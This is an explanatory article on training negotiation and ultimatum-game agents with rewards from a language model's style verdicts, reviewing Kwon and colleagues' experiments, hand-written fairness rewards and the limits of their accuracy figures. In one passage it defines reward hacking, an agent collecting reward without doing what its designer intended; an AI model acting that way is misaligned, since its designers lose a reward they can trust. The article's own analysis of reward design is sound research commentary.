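# Training negotiation and game agents in a chosen style with language-model rewards

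## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, starts in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls one complete run, from the first state to the last, an episode. An episode might be a single round of a game or a negotiation from the opening offer to the final agreement. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward. If the reward is points, the agent learns to collect points, and training does not distinguish between collecting them graciously and wearing the other side down.

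How an agent negotiates may matter to the person it represents. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a salary negotiation, where a working mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who hopes to get on well with the company may want a versatile one. Stubbornness and versatility are styles, meaning ways of playing that a user asks for beyond winning or scoring points. The paper proposes using a language model to score the agent's style. The model is given an account of what the agent did and outputs whether it fits the style the user described. That output becomes the agent's reward, called a language-model reward.

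Language models are an attractive source of rewards because they are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they should have some grasp of what people mean by "stubborn" without being given a definition. But that writing presumably also contains a great deal of approval for even splits, cooperation and closing the deal, so a user who wants an agent that rejects anything under 60% might get rewards that favor ordinary fairness instead. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and it depends on exactly how the rewards are made.

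### Why not just write a formula?

A reward for points is easy to write as a formula that adds up the value of whatever the agent ends up with. A reward for being a "versatile negotiator" is harder to write as a formula. A bonus for every new proposal would reward the agent for making many offers that nobody could accept. A penalty for repeating a proposal would miss an agent that makes one offer and then agrees to whatever comes back, though few people would call that agent versatile. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) warns that poorly defined reward functions can lead to unintended behaviour or make learning much slower. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent collects the reward without doing what the designer intended.

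The other traditional method is to collect many past negotiations, have people label each one as versatile or not, and train a small model to predict the labels. This takes a lot of labelling, and people have to repeat the whole process when a user wants a different style.

### The loop, step by step

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function R takes a state and an action and returns a real number. Kwon and colleagues replace it with a text prompt, a language model and two small pieces of hand-written code. The prompt, ρ, joins four strings:

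- ρ1 describes the task, for instance that two people are negotiating over some objects.
- ρ2 comes from the user and conveys the style, either through labelled examples or through a description in words.
- ρ3 is the episode written out as text.
- ρ4 asks whether the agent's behaviour in ρ3 satisfies what the user wanted.

The code that turns an episode into ρ3 is the parser f. The code that turns the model's reply into a number is the parser g, and it returns only 0 or 1. With "+" for joining text, the whole reward fits on one line:

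r = g(LLM(ρ1 + ρ2 + ρ3 + ρ4)), where ρ3 = f(episode)

The user writes ρ2 once, before training starts. After that, only ρ3 changes from episode to episode. Nobody fine-tunes the language model, and all its information about the user is in the prompt. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the resulting number.

Kwon and colleagues illustrate the loop with an agent, Alice, who bargains with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. The user wants Alice to be versatile and has supplied an example as ρ2. In it, Alice first asks for a book and a hat, Bob asks for the hat, Alice switches to a book and a ball, and they reach a deal. The user labels the example "yes" and gives the reason that Alice suggested different proposals.

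Alice now plays a new episode. She asks for a book and a hat, and Bob asks for the hat. She repeats her request, and the two agree, with five points each. The parser f converts the episode, including the agreement and the score, into a few lines of text. The question ρ4 is whether Alice is a versatile negotiator. The model outputs "No", which the parser g converts to a reward of 0. Alice's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up her policy) are then updated, and the process repeats with another episode.

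The deal in this illustration was perfectly even and would have satisfied most onlookers, but it receives no reward because the user asked about versatility and Alice repeated herself. A scoring model that sticks to the stated style must consistently withhold reward from such deals.

How does a 0 change Alice? Her training closely follows the earlier work of Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, which uses an algorithm named REINFORCE. After a complete dialogue of length T, the algorithm gives the agent's move at time t the credit

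R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the reward for the whole dialogue and μ is the running average of rewards so far. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (Lewis and colleagues used 0.95), so later moves count for more. Training makes moves with positive credit more probable and moves with negative credit less probable. Suppose 30% of Alice's episodes so far have earned a 1, so μ is 0.3. A "Yes" (r = 1) then gives her final move a credit of +0.7, and a "No" (r = 0) gives it −0.3, which discourages that move. But if the model had answered "No" to every episode from the start, μ and all the credits would be 0, and Alice would learn nothing.

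This reward carries little information, because a long negotiation yields only a single yes or no. A negotiation that almost showed the style earns the same 0 as one that didn't show it at all. Kwon and colleagues list binary rewards as a limitation and suggest that the probabilities the model assigns to its words could provide a graded score. The verdict also replaces the negotiation's points as the reward, so a stubborn Alice who wrecks the deal and scores no points can still earn the full reward if the model labels her stubborn.

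In rare cases, a reply contained neither "Yes" nor "No". The experimenters skipped these episodes in training and excluded them from the evaluation, so their accuracy figures cover only the replies that g could parse.

### The three test games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers a responder a share of it. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. The agent plays the responder and sees the proposed split before deciding. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair, and they disagree about what counts as unfair. This makes the game a convenient test, because a user can pick a fairness threshold and anyone can check whether the agent respects it.

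In a two-player matrix game, each player picks one of two actions, and the pair of choices determines what both receive, which gives four possible outcomes. Kwon and colleagues used four classic games: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their version of Chicken pays the players 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. In these games, the user specifies a property of the outcome, such as equal rewards. Unusually, the agent has no opponent and selects one of the four joint outcomes for both players. The games therefore test whether the reward favors the right outcome and involve no strategic play.

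DealOrNoDeal is the task that involves bargaining. Lewis and colleagues created it and collected 5,808 dialogues between people playing it. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and must divide it. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. The values differ between players, but at least some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both get everything they want. If they fail to agree, or if their final selections contradict each other, both score zero.

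In one negotiation that Kwon and colleagues print, Alice and Bob divide one book, one hat and three balls. Both want the hat, which is worth 7 points to each of them. Each ball is worth 1 point to Alice and nothing to Bob, while the book is worth 3 points to Bob and nothing to Alice. If Alice gets the hat and the balls, she scores 10 and Bob scores 3, and if Bob gets the hat and the book, the scores are reversed.

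Alice and Bob negotiate through coded moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree or end), whereas the people in the original dataset typed ordinary English. Kwon and colleagues chose coded moves because they wanted to study strategy, and generating fluent English is hard and can degenerate. A negotiation can last up to 100 steps. Alice first learns to imitate the human dialogues, then trains with the language-model reward on 250 negotiation set-ups. Bob is a fixed imitator of human play. The scoring model's prompt contains both players' private values and the final score, which is more information than either player has.

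Only DealOrNoDeal ran the loop as described above, with the model scoring new behaviour throughout training. Because queries to the model were expensive, the experimenters collected all the verdicts for the two one-step games in batches and trained the agents on the saved answers. In the ultimatum game, these covered 50 proposed splits. In the matrix games, the prompt listed the four outcomes and asked which of them had the desired property, so there was no ρ3, and a person read the replies because their wording varied too much for code to parse. Using saved verdicts does little harm in a one-step game, because the verdict on a given outcome does not depend on when it is requested. However, experiments on these two games cannot show what happens when an agent's behaviour shifts during training and the model has to judge episodes that look less and less like the user's examples.

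### Two kinds of accuracy

The method is meant to spare users from writing exact rules for a style, but the experimenters needed such rules to check whether it worked. For each style they used a style rule, an exact test that a computer can apply to an episode. The prompts do not state this rule explicitly, so the scoring model has to infer it from the user's examples or from the name of the goal.

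Write s(e) = 1 when episode e satisfies the style rule and s(e) = 0 when it does not. Two measures follow.

- Labelling accuracy is the share of the language model's verdicts during training that agree with the rule, which is to say the share of episodes where r = s(e).
- Agent accuracy is the share of the agent's behaviour after training that satisfies the rule, the share of episodes where s(e) = 1.

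Labelling accuracy can be higher or lower than agent accuracy. In the matrix games, labelling accuracy averaged 0.61 and agent accuracy 0.88. In DealOrNoDeal, labelling accuracy was 0.90 and agent accuracy 0.80.

An agent can do better than its labels because it needs only one good way to behave. In Chicken, for example, two outcomes satisfy a user who wants equal rewards, the one that gives each player 2 and the one that gives both players nothing. A language model that labels only the first as correct misses half the answer, but an agent rewarded only for that outcome will learn to choose it and will satisfy the rule every time.

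Conversely, a model can label accurately and still be a poor source of reward. If nine in ten of an untrained agent's negotiations lack the style, a model that always answers "No" labels with 90% accuracy, but by the credit formula above the agent learns nothing from it. Learning depends on whether the model recognises the rare episodes that do show the style, and accuracy averaged over all episodes can be high even when it doesn't.

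Training also adds its own noise, so Kwon and colleagues trained another set of agents directly on the style rule, without a language model, for comparison. In DealOrNoDeal, these true-reward agents reached an agent accuracy of only 0.84, so most of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect score is not due to the language model's mistakes.

Neither measure shows whether the errors are random or systematic. An agent that misses its style one time in five gets the same percentage whether its misses are random or all come from giving in to a fair offer.

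### The scoring model and its age

All the main results use one language model, text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The experimenters ran it at temperature 0, which makes it pick the most probable next word every time, so the same prompt should get the same verdict. They repeated each training run with three random seeds.

The paper dates from February 2023. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement that July and shut it down on 4 January 2024. The recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was itself due to shut down on 28 September 2026, and GPT-5 has a retirement date in December 2026. Nobody can rerun the original experiments with the original model through OpenAI's service, and there seems to be no published repeat with a model from 2025 or 2026. The design of the loop is still valid, but the numbers are best read as a record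 of what a 2022-era model could do with these prompts.

Kwon and colleagues compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with only one other scoring model, the weaker GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion. With GPT-2, labelling accuracy was 15% lower on average and agent accuracy was 49% lower. A scoring model better than GPT-3 might therefore improve the agent by much more than it improves labelling accuracy, but that is a guess from a single comparison. In DealOrNoDeal, agents trained on the true reward were not far ahead of those trained with GPT-3, so there may be little room for improvement there.

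## Turning a style into something that can be checked

Labelling accuracy and agent accuracy both depend on the rule that defines the style. If the rule for "stubborn" is a poor match for what people mean by the word, an agent can satisfy it every time and still be no use to the person who asked for a stubborn agent. Experimenters therefore have to define the style first. Kwon and colleagues chose thirteen such rules, and some fit the ordinary meaning of the word much better than others.

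### Which offers to reject

In the ultimatum game, the rules concern which offers the responder turns down:

- 30%: reject any offer below 30% of the money.
- 60%: reject any offer below 60%.
- $10: reject an unfair offer if it is worth less than $10, and accept any other unfair offer.
- $100: the same, with $100 as the cut-off.
- Exactly 50%: reject everything except an even split.

The percentage rules work well because the user's preference is already a number. Kwon and colleagues imagine a student who holds out for 30% and a wealthier person who holds out for 60%. The dollar rules are stranger because they give no cut-off for "unfair" (presumably it means less than half) and ignore proportion, so a user with a $10 threshold has to accept $15 out of $1,000.

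Real people are closer to the 30% user. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (Vavra, Chang and Sanfey, 2018) notes that responders typically reject offers of around 10–20% more than half the time. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reviewed experiments from several countries and found that almost no offers were above 50% and roughly 60–80% were between 40% and 50%. A user with a 60% threshold would reject nearly every offer that people actually make.

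Any fixed threshold is also a simplification. Vavra and colleagues had 62 people play 180 rounds each, with €20 to divide in every round. Every five rounds, the participants saw a chart of what the next group of proposers had supposedly offered before. Half of the participants systematically changed which offers they accepted based on the chart, and people accepted low offers more readily when they expected them. For the participants who adjusted, "I reject unfair offers" doesn't correspond to any single percentage.

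### Four goals for a matrix game

The goals for the matrix games are standard terms from economics and philosophy:

- Total welfare: the two rewards add up to as much as possible.
- Equality: both players get the same reward.
- Rawlsian fairness: the smaller of the two rewards is as large as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: neither player could get more without the other getting less.

Here the rule is the definition of the term. Its everyday meaning can still be narrower, since few users who ask for equality want the outcome in Chicken where both players get nothing.

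The matrix games have a bigger weakness as a test of style. In Chicken, the outcome that gives each player 2 points satisfies all four goals. An agent that always chose it would pass every test without any information about which goal the user had picked. The same is true of mutual cooperation in the usual versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

In the textbook version of Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. If they meet, one is happier than the other, and if they miss each other, both get nothing. They get equal payoffs only when they miss each other, so a user who insists on equality is asking for something most people would consider silly.

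### Four ways to negotiate

The four rules for DealOrNoDeal describe Alice's side of the negotiation:

- Versatile: Alice does not make the same proposal more than once.
- Stubborn: Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal.
- Push-over: Alice ends with fewer points than Bob.
- Competitive: Alice ends with more points than Bob.

The versatile rule only forbids repeats, so an Alice who makes one offer and then gives in still passes.

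The stubborn rule checks whether Alice repeats a proposal, regardless of what she proposes. In the negotiation over one book, one hat and three balls, the hat is worth 7 points to each player. If Alice twice offers Bob the hat and the book and keeps only the balls, she counts as stubborn, even though the deal gives Bob 10 points and her 3. If she instead demands the hat and three balls, then the hat and two balls, then the hat and one ball, she counts as versatile because she never repeats a proposal, even though she never gives up the item that matters most to both players.

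The rule also doesn't specify how many repeats count as "repeatedly". If a single repeat is enough, every negotiation is either versatile or stubborn, never both. Alice would then be versatile even if she accepted Bob's first offer without making any of her own.

The push-over and competitive styles depend only on the final scores. If Alice bargains hard but gets 8 points to Bob's 9, she is a push-over, and if she gets 2 points to his 1, she is competitive. She can't see Bob's private values, so she doesn't know during the negotiation whether she is ahead. A tie satisfies neither rule, and neither does a failed negotiation, since both players score zero.

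The styles also overlap. Kwon and colleagues print one negotiation by each of their four trained agents, all over the same book, hat and balls. The versatile Alice keeps changing her request and ends with 2 points to Bob's 7, so she is also a push-over. The push-over Alice makes one proposal, accepts Bob's reply and loses 3 to 10. She never repeats herself, so she is also versatile. The stubborn Alice repeatedly asks for the hat and one ball while Bob keeps asking for the hat, and they reach no deal.

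### Which rules conflict with conventional play

Conventional play is what a typical person would probably approve of, such as even splits, mutual cooperation and reaching agreement. The thirteen rules differ a lot in how far they depart from it.

| Rule | Conflict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30% threshold | Little | Many people also reject very low offers |
| $10 and $100 thresholds | Some | The user must accept a tiny share of a large sum |
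| Exactly 50% | Some | The user turns down 49%, and also 70% |
| 60% threshold | Strong | The user turns down an even split |
| Total welfare, Rawlsian fairness, Pareto-optimality | Little | Mutual cooperation usually satisfies them |
| Equality | Little, except in Battle of the Sexes | Both players may have to get nothing |
| Versatile | Little | Fresh proposals help to reach a deal |
| Push-over | Some | The deal is lopsided, though at least there is one |
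| Competitive | Strong | The deal is lopsided in the agent's own favor |
| Stubborn | Strong | Repeating a demand can wreck the deal |

A language model that ignored the user's request and approved of whatever seemed decent would still produce accurate rewards for total welfare, and fairly accurate ones for the 30% threshold. High accuracy on those rules is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the stated style. The 60%, competitive and stubborn rules are much better tests, because a model that defaulted to ordinary fairness would misjudge many episodes.

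### Writing the reward by hand

A designer who can state a style exactly can also skip the language model and reward the style directly. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this for DealOrNoDeal in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, to fix a flaw in the usual training method. In that method, an agent learns to collect points by practising against a model that imitates human dialogues. Nearly 80% of those dialogues end in agreement, so the imitating model tends to agree to almost anything. The agent therefore never learns to compromise, although people are less obliging and often walk away.

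One dialogue in Chawla and colleagues' paper shows the problem. Alice and Bob are dividing two books, one hat and three balls. Alice values each book at 1 point, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. Bob values the books at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. Alice demands the hat and all the balls, and Bob agrees, so she scores 8 and he scores 0.

Chawla and colleagues replaced Alice's points with a formula that Fehr and Schmidt had devised to explain why people in experiments care about fairness. If x is the agent's points and y is the partner's, the reward is

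U = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The coefficient a is the penalty for each point the agent is behind, and b is the penalty for each point it is ahead. The selfish personality has a = b = 0, so only its own points matter. The fair personality has a = b = 0.75.

The table applies both personalities to the deal that Alice got and to three other ways the negotiation could have ended.

| Alice gets | Alice's points | Bob's points | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
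|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and three balls | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2 |
| Two books and three balls | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 7.25 |
| One book and three balls | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice could have swapped the hat for the two books without losing any points, and Bob would have gone from 0 points to 7. The selfish reward is 8 either way, so it gives her no reason to look for the swap. The fair reward rises from 2 to 7.25 with the swap. It is also slightly higher for the 8–7 deal than for the equal 7–7 deal, so a fair agent will accept a little inequality in exchange for an extra point.

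With a = 0 and b = −1, the agent earns a bonus for every point of its lead, which comes close to the competitive style. Chawla and colleagues list this setting as "selfish and envious" but did not train an agent with it. It falls outside Fehr and Schmidt's theory, which requires b to be at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than a. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being ahead, but left them out because they would have had almost no effect on the outcome of the experiments they studied. A reward designer can still use a negative b.

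The formula can also give a rejection threshold for the ultimatum game. If the proposer offers a share s that is less than half, accepting gives the responder s − a(1 − 2s) and rejecting gives 0, so the responder should accept only if s is at least a/(1 + 2a). For the fair personality of Chawla and colleagues, this threshold is 0.75/2.5, or 0.3, so that personality would behave just like the 30% user in this game.

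No choice of a and b reproduces the 60% user's behavior, because an even split involves no inequality, so accepting it is always worth 0.5, more than rejecting it. The "exactly 50%" rule doesn't fit either, because within the theory's limits on a and b, a responder accepts every offer of half or more. Kwon and colleagues still call the rule inequity aversion, the term Fehr and Schmidt use for their theory.

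Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. The fair agent is therefore much more averse to inequality than the average person, whose a implies a rejection threshold of about 24%. The selfish agent is less averse than most people, since Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority.

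The formula also applies beyond bargaining over books and hats. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) uses the same idea to model fairness among agents that trade and vote in a simulated economy.

### The same reward with different training partners

Chawla and colleagues also varied the agents' practice partner, which was either the model that imitated human dialogues, an agent already trained with the selfish reward, or an agent already trained with the fair one. Combining the two rewards with the three partners gave six agents. Each was a small neural network that negotiated in plain English and trained on nearly 16,000 dialogues. Both sides got 0 points if a dialogue reached 20 messages, so an agent practising against a selfish partner could learn that it would score nothing if neither side gave way.

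The researchers then recruited people through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, to negotiate with the agents. They analysed 583 negotiations, about 100 per agent, and each person took part only once. The table gives average points, counting a walkaway as 0 for both sides.

| Reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
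| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% |

Overall, the selfish and fair agents' own points did not differ significantly. When a deal was reached, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28, but negotiations that ended in a walkaway offset that advantage. People scored higher against fair agents (5.73 points on average, compared with 5.16), were more satisfied with the outcome, and liked those agents better.

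The last row of the table is surprising. An agent rewarded only for its own points, and trained against another such agent, left people with more points than any of the other five agents. Chawla and colleagues think it learned to give in because its training partner wouldn't. On average it scored slightly lower than the people it played, so the push-over rule would fit it better than the competitive rule, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

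A style can appear without anyone rewarding it, as it did in one of the other selfish agents, which was trained against a fair partner. In a negotiation with a person over a book, a hat and four balls, the agent asked for the book and the hat, which were worth all 10 of its points. The person offered it only the book, which would have given the agent 8 points and the person 5. The agent repeated its proposal, and the person walked away. By the rule that Kwon and colleagues use, this agent was stubborn, although its reward contained nothing about repeating proposals.

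A designer can write down exactly what an agent should value and still not know what style it will learn, because the style also depends on the partner it practises with. The only way to find out is to check the trained agent's behaviour.

These results have some weak points. In nearly 30% of the negotiations, the person and the agent entered different final deals, usually because one side had recorded the deal incorrectly. The researchers settled those cases by hand and discarded the few they couldn't resolve. All the participants were native English speakers from the United States. Since nobody met the same agent twice, the study could not measure what a selfish agent loses when its partner remembers it.

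### When a formula is enough

A formula is enough when the style depends only on things the software already records, such as points, shares and repeated offers. All thirteen rules above meet that condition, so Kwon and colleagues could train agents directly on them for comparison. Sometimes a designer can produce a style without training. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) created "stingy" opponents by giving GPT-4-turbo a price limit that let it keep at least a set share of the surplus, such as 70% or 80%.

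When a formula can measure a style well enough, it has advantages over a language model. It takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and can separate deals that narrowly miss the style from deals that miss it badly. For example, two deals that are both worth 8 points to Alice get fair rewards of 7.25 and 2.

But someone has to choose the numbers, and few users could say whether they want a to be 0.75 or 0.4. Kwon and colleagues make a similar point about the ultimatum game, where a user may not know that their threshold is 32.4% but can easily point to splits they would be happy with. In that case a formula exists but the user can't supply it, so a language model that infers it from examples saves them some work.

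The language model matters more when nobody has a formula at all. Kwon and colleagues asked ten people to choose a negotiating style, and besides the four listed above they came up with styles such as polite, considerate and ambitious. Whether a message is considerate depends on what it says and what came before it, and no count of points or repeats will capture that. (Even a language model would have had little to go on here, because an Alice who is limited to coded moves can only be polite by making or accepting particular offers.)

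Researchers can calculate exact accuracy only for styles with an exact rule, but those are the styles that need a language model least. For a style like "considerate", they have to ask people whether the agent's behavior fits.

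## Teaching a rejection threshold by example in the ultimatum game

Kwon and colleagues used the ultimatum game to test whether GPT-3 could learn a user's rejection rule from labelled splits and then reward an agent for following it. They tried five rules with two kinds of prompt. The long prompt had ten labelled splits without explanations, and the short prompt had one with a brief explanation.

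### What the prompts looked like

The experimenters generated ten splits at random. The 30% and 60% users had the same ten splits and differed only in how they labelled them. The $10 and $100 users also shared a set. For the short prompt, the experimenters picked one of the ten splits.

Paraphrased, the long prompt for the 30% user runs like this:

- The task: P1 proposes how to split $10. If P2 rejects the split, both get nothing.
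- Ten examples, such as: P1 offers P2 $5.79 and P2 rejects it. Is the outcome desirable? No.
- The new episode: P1 offers P2 $0.79 and P2 rejects it.
- The question: is the outcome desirable?

The short prompt keeps only the example in which P2 rejects $0.22. Instead of just "Yes", it gives the reasoning that $0.22 is less than $3, so P2 should reject the offer and the outcome is desirable. The new episode ends with "Let's think step by step", which encourages GPT-3 to write out a similar comparison before answering.

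The paper prints three of the ten examples with the 30% user's labels. The last column below applies the 60% rule to the same offers.

| Offer that P2 rejects | 30% user's label | 60% user's label |
|---|---|---|
| $0.22 of $10 | Yes | Yes |
| $5.79 of $10 | No | Yes |
| $8.72 of $10 | No | No |

Each printed example also defines a desirable outcome as one where "P2 punishes P1's selfish behavior". That wording suits the 30% user. If the 60% user's prompt had the same wording, one of its examples treated rejecting an offer of $5.79 out of $10 as punishing selfish behavior. To score this user's agent correctly, GPT-3 then had to follow the labels rather than the usual meaning of "selfish".

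### From 50 verdicts to a trained agent

The saved verdicts that served as rewards covered 50 more random splits. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the higher estimate. Its input was the proposed split and its two actions were accept and reject. After each action, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

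(r − Q(split, action))²

where r is the reward the agent received and Q is the network's estimate. In a longer game, r would be joined by an estimate of the rewards still to come, but the ultimatum game is over after one move.

Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 200 visits to each of the 50 splits if they came up equally often. After that much repetition, the agent mostly copies GPT-3's verdicts. If GPT-3 approves of rejecting $4 out of $10 on behalf of the 30% user, the agent learns to reject $4, even if GPT-3 judges other splits correctly. The network may correct a single wrong verdict, because it tends to give similar splits similar estimates, but if GPT-3 consistently applies the wrong threshold, the agent will learn it.

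### The results

For comparison, the experimenters trained a small supervised network with one hidden layer of 32 units to predict the labels, making five passes over the same examples that GPT-3 saw. The network took numbers as input, so it couldn't use the explanations. The experimenters kept whichever version did best on the 50 test splits, which gave the network a slight advantage.

These are the averages across rules and three random seeds:

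| Source of reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Supervised network | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The style rule itself | – | 1.00 |

Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-3 and the supervised network did about equally well with ten examples. The supervised network fell behind only when it had a single example, so most of the large gap between the two models' averages must come from the single-example runs. The paper doesn't specify which prompts went into those averages.

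It makes sense that ten examples are enough for a simple network, because a percentage rule has only one unknown, the threshold, and each labelled split narrows down where it can be. With ten random offers, the nearest offers below and above the threshold are about 18 percentage points apart on average. A learner that guesses the midpoint will be off by about 5 points, so it will label roughly 95% of new random splits correctly. A user willing to label ten splits therefore has little need for a language model in this game.

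### Why one split is not enough

When the experimenters removed the explanation from the short prompt, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67% on average and agent accuracy fell by 28.8%. The main reason is that the printed example alone isn't enough to determine the user's threshold. An offer of $0.22 is 2.2% of the money, so a user who wants it rejected could have any threshold above 2.2%.

The 30% user and the 60% user both approve of rejecting $0.22, so their prompts are identical without an explanation, and GPT-3 at temperature 0 should give both users the same verdicts. But the two users disagree about every offer between 30% and 60%, which is three in ten if offers are spread evenly. Each verdict on those offers must be wrong for one user, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%, however good the language model is.

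The table shows what happens if the model guesses a threshold and applies it for both users, again with evenly spread offers.

| Threshold guessed | Accuracy for 30% user | Accuracy for 60% user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 60% | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 100% (approve every rejection) | 30% | 60% | 45% |

If the reported drop is in percentage points, GPT-3 fell from about 90% to about 60%. The ambiguity alone doesn't explain a drop that large, because any guessed threshold between 30% and 60% would have averaged 85% for these two users. So GPT-3 probably wasn't just falling back on ordinary fairness. It may have repeated the "Yes" from its only example too often, which would pull the average toward the bottom row. This comparison is rough because the reported drop is an average that includes other rules.

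A single example closer to the threshold would still limit it on only one side. The 30% user's approval of rejecting $2.95 rules out thresholds of 29.5% and below, but 60% is still possible. Narrowing the threshold to about 30% requires a second example on the other side, such as a "No" for rejecting $3.05.

### What the explanation gives away

The explanation removes the ambiguity because it contains the threshold. Once the prompt includes the comparison "$0.22 < $3", GPT-3 only has to check whether each new offer is below $3. Kwon and colleagues stress that they never explicitly mention the user's objective in the prompt. That is true of the long prompt, but the explanation in the short one nearly states it.

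This matters for the users the experiment was meant to help. Someone who doesn't know that their threshold is 32.4% can't write "$0.22 < $3.24". They might write that 22 cents is insulting, which fits a 10% threshold as well as a 60% one. Writing the explanation requires already knowing the threshold, and a programmer could turn that number into a reward with one line of code. The short prompt is still convenient for a user who knows the number but can't program, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 can discover a threshold the user can't state.

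The explanation also gives GPT-3 reasoning to imitate. When the example answer is just "Yes", some of the lost accuracy could come from GPT-3 no longer writing out the comparison. A fairer test of inference would keep the step-by-step format and replace "$3" with a vague reason.

### How well did the 60% rule do?

*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) summarises experiments in which human responders almost always accepted even splits and often rejected offers below 30%. The 60% rule is the most interesting of the five because it goes against that pattern.

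Kwon and colleagues present the results for each percentage rule in a bar chart and give no number for the 60% rule in the text. Suppose that 0.91 is the average over all five rules, weighted equally. GPT-3 scored 1.0 on "exactly 50%", so the other four rules averaged about 0.89. Accuracy on the 60% rule could then be anywhere from 0.55, if all the errors fell on it, to 1.0, if none did.

The paper also gives a spread of ±0.27 around the 0.91. This is close to √(0.91 × 0.09) ≈ 0.29, the largest standard deviation that scores between 0 and 1 can have with that average, which occurs only when every score is 0 or 1. The spread therefore probably describes individual verdicts, which are either right or wrong, and can't show how much the rules differed.

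Even a high score on the 60% rule would be hard to interpret, because a scorer that approved of rejecting any offer under half would still be right on about 90% of random splits. It would differ from a scorer that follows the user's 60% rule only on offers between 50% and 60%, and a random set of 50 offers would contain about five of those.

The long prompt also makes this rule harder to apply. The short prompt for the 60% user presumably compared $0.22 with $6, so GPT-3 could again answer by arithmetic alone. With the long prompt, it had to infer from the labels that this user considers $5.79 too little, which is a much better test of whether it follows an unusual preference.

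### A perfect score that means little

Both GPT-3 and the supervised network scored perfectly on the rule of rejecting every offer except an exactly even split. Kwon and colleagues write that both achieved this trivially.

The likely reason is that the test contained no even splits, so a scorer that approved every rejection would always be right. The offers in the printed prompts are random amounts to the cent, and only one of the 1,001 possible offers from $0.00 to $10.00 is an even split. If the 50 test offers were chosen the same way, there was only about a 5% chance that any of them was $5.00.

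The supervised network's perfect score supports this explanation. A network trained on one labelled split, or on ten splits with the same label, cannot learn that $5.00 is special. It can learn to give the same answer every time, which was apparently enough for a perfect score.

An agent trained on such rewards might well also reject even splits, the only offers its user wants to accept. A proper test of the rule would have needed many even splits and near misses such as $4.90 and $5.10. The perfect score is no evidence that GPT-3 understood the rule, and it probably raises the average in the results table.

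### Removing the task description

Kwon and colleagues also tried leaving out the opening description of the game. With the short prompt, labelling accuracy rose by 8% on average and agent accuracy by 9%. With the long prompt, labelling accuracy fell by 4.4% and agent accuracy by 5.3%. The researchers concluded that the description had no clear effect.

The description seems to add little except that a rejection leaves both players with nothing, since the examples already show one player proposing a split and the other rejecting it. The changes are also small in absolute terms. With 50 test splits, a change of 8 percentage points amounts to four splits per rule.

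Removing the sentence about punishing selfish behaviour would have been more informative than removing the task description. That sentence stays in every example when the task description is removed, and it is the part of the prompt most likely to bias GPT-3 toward ordinary fairness. The paper reports no test without it.

### Later work on the same game

Kwon and colleagues released their prompts and training code, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer scoring model. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes comparing an offer with $3, but the 85% limit would still apply when the 30% and 60% users share a single unexplained example.

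Most later studies of language models in this game have the models play it. *Social Contract AI* (2023) compares an AI assistant's offers with those of simulated users, and *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tests ten leading models as proposers.

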